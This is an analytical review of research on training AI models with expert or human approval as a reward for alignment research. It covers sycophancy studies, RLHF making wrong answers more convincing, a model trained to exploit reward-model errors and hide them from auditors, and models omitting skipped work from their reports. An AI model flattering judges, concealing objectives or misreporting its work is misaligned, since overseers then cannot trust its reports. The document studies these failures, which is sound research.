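Only six of the 43 ideas concerned safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) looked at safety research specifically, but collected opinions rather than results. Ten AI safety researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and four of them read each proposal. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time.

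Judges who agree that rarely can't be very accurate. If two judges are equally accurate, with a chance p of picking the better proposal, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 0.53, p must be about 0.62. Even if the two never made the same mistake, they could be right at most 76.5% of the time on average.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among judgements that a researcher marked as strongly confident, agreement with researchers from outside the pair rose to 68%. Across all confidence levels, agreement after discussion was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. A developer could train only on the confident judgements, but they made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

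More experiments would settle only some of the disagreements. About 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently, and 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the researchers' clearest preferences. The best model, Fable 5, got 60% right, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models' scores were within noise of chance. One of these models was Opus 4.5, which stood in for a human expert in Ye and Benton's training, so human safety researchers might not choose the plans it approves of. However, the benchmark has only 92 pairs, and one model wrote all the proposals, which may make them unusually hard to tell apart.

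### Citations and personal taste as rewards

Citations are a more readily available record of what researchers value. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 720,000 pairs of papers, each from the same field and year, to train models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. A model built on Qwen3-30B was right 83% of the time on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in the training data.

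A smaller version of this citation predictor then supplied the reward for training a model to propose follow-ups to existing papers. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, the predictor compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons it won. A panel of three strong language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's ideas to those of the same model before this training 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from an ordinary model that had never learned to predict citations, the panel still preferred the trained model's ideas 73% of the time, so most of the gain didn't depend on citations.

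Nobody carried out these ideas either. The predictor had learned from the abstracts of finished papers, whose claims are usually supported by results, whereas the trained model writes abstracts for studies that don't exist. The predictor also seems to have learned something closer to general appeal than to correctness, because it predicted peer-review scores and online attention at least as well as citations. Even citations don't guarantee correctness, since papers that share a popular mistake can cite one another for years.

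*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) trained models on the taste of one rater at a time. Two PhD students and three language models each rated 2,000 ideas. *TIGER* fitted a separate reward model to each rater's ratings and used it to train a small model to write ideas. Each student then compared ideas from the model trained on their ratings with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much older general-purpose model. One student preferred the trained model's ideas in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30. Neither result is clearly better than chance.

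The raters' preferences differed a lot. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted 92% of Haiku's other preferences but only 46% of one student's.

Before TIGER's reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, without promotional wording or unsupported certainty, to keep persuasive writing from raising its score. This would remove plan A's confident tone, but it would keep the daily schedule and wouldn't add the missing check. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the three model raters, preferred the full method's ideas to those of a version trained without rewriting in 45 of 76 comparisons, which could be chance. The difference was much clearer when the full method was compared with a version trained without a separate judge that penalised unsupported claims, unworkable plans and similar faults. Terra preferred the full method in 69 of those 76 comparisons.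 But these tests measure what a rater prefers, and Gu and colleagues say that assessing an idea's scientific impact requires carrying out the study.

### Forecasting which idea will work

A reward model could instead predict how an experiment will turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could tell which of two published ideas, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, had done better on a set of benchmarks. For ideas about language processing, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could look up papers was right 64.4% of the time and beat 25 human experts by a large margin.

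Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger dataset of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea whichever one was shown first, so guessing would score about 25%. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters scored 77%, and GPT-5 scored 61%. In fields outside language processing, both models scored about 46%.

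They also used reinforcement learning to train models that explain their forecasts, rewarding correct answers in the required format. The best of these were right about 71% of the time, but one version's explanations became superficial, such as that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. A developer who used this model as a judge would get fairly good verdicts but unreliable reasons for them.

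Published results leave out many failed ideas, so these models may do worse on unfiltered proposals. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested models on new ideas. Three models wrote and implemented 288 ideas for changing a working program on eight data-science tasks. Five models then predicted each new score from the idea and the code. The best, Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions correlated at 0.7 with the results.

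That is far higher than the correlations in the study of executed ideas, but the task was easier. The models saw the code, and each outcome was one number on a familiar kind of problem. Bansal and colleagues had also asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which probably made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart than if all had been sincere attempts to improve it. They conclude that predictions can help researchers decide what to run first but can't replace running the experiments.

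### Choosing experiments by their results

Models do much better when they can see results as they go. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same eight AI research tasks, on topics including training language models and protecting them against adversarial prompts. The model or person described each experiment and interpreted the result, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one processor. The final score came from test data that the model or person never saw, so a persuasive description could not raise the score.

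Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency by how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

The multiplier is the expert's time divided by the model's, so it is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt, including salary. The weak results of a 2024 model are therefore an outdated guide to how well AI can choose experiments, at least on problems like these.

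But nobody rated the experiments before the coding agent ran them, so TasteVal can't show whether expert approval would have predicted which ones were good. Opus 5.5 could also correct itself after each result, while a model writing a plan for approval gets no results.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that were easy to score. For four of them, they also made a version that hid the scores and the scoring method. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, although the experts the models were compared with had seen their own scores. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. If the effect is real, it is a concern for alignment research, which often has no agreed measure of progress.

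The benchmark also didn't test the choice of which problem to work on. Some experts were more careful about evidence than Fable 5.1. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

TasteVal only tested existing models, but Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on experimental results in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They built a system that automatically carries out ideas for training small language models, and used the measured performance as the reward for Qwen3-30B. The average idea improved but the best ones didn't, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement.

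Searching for ideas without changing the model's weights worked better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the results of earlier ideas before proposing new ones, and raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course reached 68.8% on the same task. On a second task, Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

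An idea's result also depended on which model wrote the code. On the mathematics task, 84% of Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when Sonnet 4.5 implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. A good idea can therefore receive no credit because of a bug in its code.

### What running an alignment proposal can test

The best way to test a method meant to improve a current model is to apply it and measure the change, as Anthropic's automated researchers did.

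An experiment meant to find something out is harder to score, because a striking result doesn't make it a good experiment. Suppose a developer runs both plans for the chatbot study. Under plan A, the chatbot behaves much better on the test prompts. Under plan B, which uses prompts matched for length and tone, it behaves no differently. If the reward rises with the size of the effect, plan A scores higher because it didn't match its prompts. A better reward would depend on whether the result holds when the experiment is repeated more carefully, but someone would first have to realise which check was missing.

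Running the plan can help people realise this, as it did when the reviewers in the 43-idea study noticed problems that earlier reviewers had overlooked. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) proposes judging interpretability research by a record of what the research agent ran as well as its written account. Such a record could reveal a failed run that the agent left out of its account, but it wouldn't show that plan A needed matched prompts, because nothing in the record would be false.

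The labor required limits how often developers can do any of this. Ye and Benton's direct training graded roughly 100,000 plans, and carrying out that many at 103 hours per idea would take about 5,000 working years. Automated execution is much cheaper, but so far it suits short computing experiments with a clear score. For longer projects, a developer could carry out a sample of the plans to check the judges but would still have to train on ratings or forecasts.

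Many alignment proposals are about systems more capable than any that exist, and Baig and colleagues note that research forecasting the risks of such systems has no ground truth to check against. Testing a proposal on present models removes only part of the uncertainty about whether it will work on more capable ones. Suppose an expert thinks a method has a 60% chance of working on present models and, if it does, a 50% chance of also working on their successors. If a method that fails now will also fail later, its chance of working on the successors is 30%. A successful experiment raises this to 50%. Repeating the experiment on the same models can't raise it further, because the expert still has to judge whether the result carries over.

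Ordinary machine learning has a milder version of this problem. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) warns that the ideas that do best at small scale may not work at larger scales or on other datasets. Machine learning researchers can usually check by running the larger experiment. Alignment researchers can do something similar with a series of existing models by counting how often a method that works on one also works on the next, more capable one. As with approved low-stakes safety cases, a good record is evidence only about systems similar to those already tested.

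The count would be misleading if the next system had an ability that changed the test. For example, a system that could tell it was in an experiment might behave well only until the experiment ended, which would make a failed method appear to work.

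## Whether approval training teaches models to flatter and mislead

Expert ratings are an imperfect guide to good research even when nobody uses them as a reward. Training a model on them could make them a worse guide, because the model might learn to tell judges what they want to hear or to make its mistakes harder to find. Researchers have tested for both, though mostly on everyday questions rather than research proposals.

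### What people's ratings reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often gave up correct answers when a user questioned them, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers have long since replaced these models, but the researchers also studied the human ratings used in such training.

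*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined 15,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model used the labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices. The model's predictions were right 71% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

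In a second test, the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored answers to users who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

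Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They couldn't always tell which answer was right, and the answers that agreed with a misconception weren't flattering them, because they weren't the users who held it. Their position is closer to that of an expert reading an unfamiliar alignment proposal.

Training on such ratings had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model made answers less likely to repeat a user's mistakes, but reinforcement learning made them more likely to. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so approval reward wasn't its only source.

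### Feedback from users and from annotators

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

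OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The incident shows that a developer can mistake approval for improvement in a real product. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Most of the approval came from people rating answers to their own questions, whereas trained annotators usually rate answers to other people's questions or to ones they wrote for the job.

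*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared several groups of judges. It counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or doubt. A language model that had matched human labels on about 92% of test examples graded 41,783 interactions. The measure for each dataset was the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

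| Judges | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of a public chatbot-comparison site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, all three groups modestly preferred agreeable answers, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The groups differed most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, users of the public site strongly favoured agreement, while annotators from the five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among the site's users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among crowdworkers.

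Some of these differences may come from the questions and answers, which differed across the three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train models on the data. Still, their results are evidence against the theory that human ratings generally teach models to flatter, and they suggest that a developer can reduce the problem by choosing judges carefully.

Alignment researchers who rate proposals are more like annotators than ordinary users, but they have strong opinions about their field. Some of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues studied came from different expectations about future AI. A model trained on one expert's ratings could learn to write proposals that match that expert's expectations, as in Yudkowsky's example of the foundation and its essay contest.

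Instructions to an automated judge can also encourage agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that they expected to cause this problem. Claude Opus, whose instructions did not mention sycophancy, turned each value into a scoring guide. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each guide and on its opposite.

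After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposites. The difference is small, but it grew during training and was in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas the direction varied for 20 values chosen at random. A guide for alignment plans that rewards building constructively on a researcher's idea might similarly discourage a model from saying that the idea is flawed.

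A model can also adapt to a particular reader without further training. Across 14 models, placing a paragraph about the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect. A developer collecting expert ratings therefore has a reason not to tell the model who will read its proposals.

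### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested whether approval training makes people approve more wrong answers. Besides their programming experiment, they ran one on reading comprehension, in which a model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The researchers gave 35 experienced readers the story and three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. They paid twice as much for a correct verdict as for an incorrect one.

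One version of the model was trained with a reward model built from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. Correctness barely changed in any of the experiments, but false positives became much more common. The figures below cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Experiment | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
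|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, ten minutes per program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rise was 24.1 percentage points in the first reading experiment and 18.3 in programming. Judges in the first reading experiment gave the wrong verdict on the trained model's answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Judges put in no less effort with the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

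Before training, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which revealed its mistakes. After training, it argued more consistently, and people found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs had become better at passing those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program.

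When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of human approval, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so reinforcement learning itself didn't cause the problem. A method that reads a model's internal activations did little better than chance at detecting the failure, though it had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly.

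### What the reading model could see

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but not the story, so it could score the argument only on how convincing it sounded.

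The model being trained also received little of each story, because the code cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these excerpts didn't contain enough to answer the questions. In the researchers' reruns, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full story to both models. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

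The missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. When both faults were restored but the model was still Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. Something else about the original set-up, perhaps the older model, must have contributed to that pattern. Only a few runs were possible because each took eight processors about three days.

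They also didn't repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong, and only human judges could show whether it had. They didn't retrain the programming model either, but they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The programming result is therefore less doubtful than the reading result, but it has some of the same sort of problem.

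Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training leads models to do so. Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information intentionally, because real judges often can't check everything. This reply has some merit, since a story of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read and the human judges had three. But the judges could look for the relevant passage, whereas the reward model couldn't.

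### Proposals that nobody can check

Together, the two papers support a conditional conclusion. Training produced persuasion instead of accuracy when the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it. Suppose a model is right with probability q, and a judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability f. Then

approval rate = qa + (1 − q)f

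Suppose half of a model's answers are right (q = 0.5), and the judge approves 80% of right answers (a = 0.8) and 40% of wrong ones (f = 0.4). The judge then approves 60% of all answers. Raising accuracy to 72% raises approval to about 69%. Making wrong answers more convincing instead, so that f rises to 0.65, raises approval to 72.5%. Training will tend to follow whichever route is easier. But if the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a equals f and greater accuracy doesn't raise approval. If the model can't find the right answer either, training can only make it more persuasive.

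Much of what makes an experiment plan good doesn't resemble this case. In the chatbot study, anyone who reads plan A carefully can see that it lacks a check on the prompts' length and tone, and a model can think of that check without running anything. An expert with enough time would accept plan B more often than plan A, so training on that expert's approval would favour better plans.

Judging a finished experiment by its written report alone resembles the faulty set-up, because the judge doesn't see the evidence in the code and logs. Developers can fix this by giving the judge those files and time to examine them, just as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the reward model the story.

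They can't do the same for a claim that a method will work on a much more capable system. Neither the model nor the judge can look up the answer, so such claims are the part of an alignment proposal most like the faulty reading experiment. One difference is that the reading model had to choose an answer, while a model writing a proposal can say that nobody knows. Training will teach it to say this only if judges give it credit.

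A single score covers both the parts of a proposal that an expert can check and the claims about future systems that an expert can't. A model might therefore learn to design better controls while also learning to sound more confident about future systems. Both changes would raise its score, so a developer watching only the score couldn't tell them apart.

### A model trained to please reward models

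A model could also learn a more general habit of finding out what its judges like and supplying it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do this so that they could test whether auditors would discover it. They invented 52 reward model errors, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and research papers that presented these errors as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them.

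The model also began to exploit the five errors that the researchers had held out of the second stage, although nothing had rewarded it for this. It could even exploit errors it had only just read about. In one test, it read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers containing blocks of computer code. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, it put part of its answer in a code block, although the answer didn't need one. It was more likely to adopt a preference when the article attributed it to reward models than to people such as mathematicians or academic reviewers.

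Without the made-up documents about these supposed errors, the model exploited the held-out ones much less. Real models can also learn about their judges, since researchers publish papers on reward models' actual biases. A held-out judge therefore gives less protection, because a model that knows or can guess the judge's preferences could cater to them anyway.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B. After training on pairs of answers in which one exploited more of the errors than the other, the model also exploited held-out errors. Training it to imitate high-scoring answers didn't have this effect. This is a reason for caution about preference training in particular, though the evidence comes from one model and five held-out errors.

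Neither experiment shows that ordinary approval training produces such a model. In both, the researchers told the model about the errors and rewarded it for exploiting them, whereas real judges try to reward good work. The experiments do show that a habit of pleasing judges can extend to preferences that training didn't reward.

Marks and colleagues also trained their model to conceal what it was doing, then asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the training data all found the made-up documents, the fastest in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and never found the cause. An expert who judges a model by its proposals alone has less information than the fourth team had.

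### Overselling in research work

Models in everyday use also present their work as better than it is. In an April 2026 account for Redwood Research, Greenblatt describes research tasks he gave to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on a known weakness of language models and test some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. The parts that models skipped were typically the harder ones, where they were more likely to fail.

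The models often had the information the reader was missing. When Greenblatt asked whether a model had followed all his instructions, it typically said immediately that it hadn't. Another model built a set of multi-step questions that gave away the answer to one of the steps. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, then identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. In the faulty reading experiment, by contrast, the model usually lacked the facts it needed.

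Greenblatt suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. Suppose a report that admits a failed run scores 60, while one that omits it scores 75 if the grader misses the omission and 15 if the grader catches it. Omitting the failed run then gives a higher average score unless the grader catches at least a quarter of such omissions. Greenblatt thinks such training creates habits of appearing successful rather than a deliberate plan to deceive.

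His evidence for this cause is indirect. The behaviour is worst on tasks that are hard to grade, as it would be if this were the cause, but those tasks are often also hard to do, and he can't always tell a misleading report from an honest mistake. Opus 4.5 also tended to stop early when it was running out of room for text, and Opus 4.6, which has more room, left fewer tasks badly incomplete. He also used the models in an unusual way, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities.

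Developers' own tests of newer models show improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. Claude Fable 5 summarized coding work dishonestly 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026), which draws on Fable 5's system card (Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks). OpenAI credits better alignment in GPT-6 Astra partly to changes in how it graded answers during reinforcement learning. If poor grading causes overselling, better grading should reduce it, but OpenAI changed other parts of the training too.

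Low rates on a fixed test don't rule out problems in longer work. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's system card rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, as low. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the same card also covers 886 of Anthropic's own working sessions with Mythos 5 and describes six recurring failures. These included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. A research report with either fault could easily win approval, because a reader can't see that the model skipped a check or tell from the wording which claims are guesses.

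In April, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that developers would greatly reduce these problems within a year on tasks like his. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the result, which is true of much conceptual alignment research.

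## Whether feedback on the process removes the incentive to persuade

Greenblatt suspects that models learn to oversell because graders see a finished report and miss what it leaves out. A developer could respond by rewarding the work that leads to a result instead of the result itself. Researchers call this process-based feedback, a name they use for two different things.

Step grading gives each step of a piece of reasoning its own mark. If a model solves a mathematics problem in eight lines, the judge marks all eight, not only the answer. Advance approval rewards an action for how sensible it looks beforehand, regardless of how it turns out. For example, a manager might praise a well-reasoned decision and stand by that praise even if the decision loses money. A developer can use either method without the other. A grader could mark each step by whether solutions containing it usually end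 in the right answer, which is step grading without advance approval because the marks depend on outcomes.

An expert who rates an alignment proposal before anyone has tried it is already giving advance approval, as Opus 4.5 did when it scored plans for Ye and Benton. This advance approval is what rewards persuasion, so rewarding it instead of outcomes can't remove the incentive to persuade. Any improvement has to come from judging smaller pieces or from judges who know more.

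### Ought's argument

Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, applied the idea to alignment research early on in *The spectrum* (2022). It pointed out that people often trust things they haven't yet seen work. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold.

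Ought wanted to train AI this way for two reasons. Some tasks take so long that outcome data is expensive or impossible to collect, and Ought counted alignment research among them. It also expected capable systems to eventually game any outcome measure, by corrupting sensors or institutions if that was easier than doing the job.

The plan was to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, then collect human feedback on each. For example, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial and whether its participants were similar to them, discard the studies that fail, and summarise the rest. A judge can check whether a study was randomised without knowing whether the final advice is right.

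Feedback on the process gives a model less opportunity to persuade the judge, but it doesn't remove the incentive, because the model can also game the judge's approval of each small answer. Ought also expected developers to feel strong pressure to abandon the method, since training a whole system on one metric almost always improves that metric, though it makes the parts impossible to interpret separately. A reader of the forum version, Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, doubted that modular systems are easier to understand. He thought he could predict the failures of a system trained for a known outcome better than those of a human-written program with thousands of lines.

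### Step grading in mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic in several ways, counted wrong final answers, and had people look for faulty steps in solutions whose final answer was right.

| How the model learned | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
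|---|---|---|
| Reward for right final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of people's worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then a reward model trained on people's marks for each step | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many right answers as imitation did, but more of them rested on bad reasoning. The size of that difference is uncertain, because the people checking the steps often disagreed. Counting only faults that both checkers found would lower the 19.8% rate of bad reasoning to 7.9%, and counting faults that either found would raise it to 31.7%.

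The last two rows are nearly equal, probably because the reward model trained only on final answers was in effect checking the steps. The researchers were surprised that it agreed with people's marks for the steps more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

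Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder problems and collected far more marks. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model based on GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. It scored a solution by multiplying its estimates that each step was correct:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The reward model trained on step grades picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. A reward model trained on final answers did so for 72.4%, and taking the most common answer was right for 69.6%. The advantage of step grading grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The two reward models were trained on different data, but step grading also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

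Models have since become far better at mathematics, so these figures are useful only for comparing methods. They are also weak evidence about persuasion, because Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions against the step grader. Picking one of 1,860 solutions applies about 11 bits of selection, and the model had no chance to learn which errors the grader misses.

The researchers also used an answer key to improve the grader. They gave the human labellers mostly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the grader rated highly although the final answer was wrong. Each contained at least one step that the grader had misjudged. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. Nobody can collect convincing wrong alignment proposals like this, because there is no answer key to identify the wrong ones. The people who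 labelled steps for Uesato and colleagues had even more help, since they could see a correct solution to each problem.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, which announced the 2023 results, acknowledged that nobody knew how far they would extend beyond mathematics. Later work found problems within mathematics too. *VeriGate* (2026), citing two earlier studies, warns that a model trained directly on a step grader's scores can exploit the grader's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) attributes this to the step grader being a learned model, with the same weakness as a learned grader of final results. It replaces the grader with programmed checks, which work for steps with a formal specification but not for judging whether an experiment is informative.

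*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites earlier findings that step graders also tend to fail on problems harder than the standard ones. That is a bad sign for alignment research, where the most important proposals may be harder than anything experts have graded.

### One proposal graded whole and step by step

An expert who reads each plan as a whole, to judge how well it would find out whether a chatbot behaves better when it recognises a test, might give plan A 74 out of 100 and plan B 62, because plan A is more polished and she overlooks its missing check. If she instead marks each step with the probability that it is sound, the developer can multiply the marks, as Lightman and colleagues did. The marks below are invented.

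| Step | Plan A, each step read alone | Plan A, last step read with the others | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take test prompts from a published safety benchmark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Take ordinary prompts from a chatbot's logs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Check that the two sets match in length and tone | absent | absent | 0.90 |
| Run the chatbot on both sets and score its behaviour | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
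| Attribute any difference to the chatbot recognising a test | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.59 |

Step grading helps by removing the reward for plan A's daily schedule, because an extra step can get a mark of at most 1, which leaves the product unchanged. But plan B's check is also an extra step, and its mark lowers plan B's score. If the expert reads each step in isolation, plan A still scores higher, and training would teach the model to leave such checks out.

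The ranking changes only if she asks whether the last step follows from the others and notices that benchmark prompts and logged prompts probably differ in style, which she overlooked when she read the plan as a whole. Marking the steps prompts her to ask that question, but she still has to know enough to answer it.

A model trained on these marks could respond by adding the check or by adding a sentence assuring her that the two sets are comparable. If that sentence raised her mark for the last step from 0.20 to 0.70, plan A would score 0.60 and narrowly beat plan B, so the model would still have an incentive to persuade her, concentrated on that one sentence.

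Separate marks give a developer information that a single score does not. If a model's controls improve while its claims about future systems grow bolder, the developer can see both changes and refuse credit for the claims. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step grading beyond mathematics, has a strict rule of this kind, under which a step counts as bad if checking it would take extensive effort. A line in plan A asserting that the result will hold for next year's system would make the plan fail under that rule, but so would a correct argument about that system that took an expert a month to verify.

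### Sound steps that add up to a mistake

Plan A's flaw comes from taking test prompts from a benchmark and ordinary prompts from logs, then comparing the results. Each source is reasonable on its own, so a judge who approves each choice separately can approve the whole plan without looking at the flaw.

Such flaws are harder to check for as a project grows. A judge can check 20 steps one at a time, but those steps form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most are harmless, and the judge needs some idea of which to check. Uesato and colleagues note that decisions that look innocuous can have large effects in aggregate. The ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagined, all relying on one mistaken theory, have the same problem on a larger scale.

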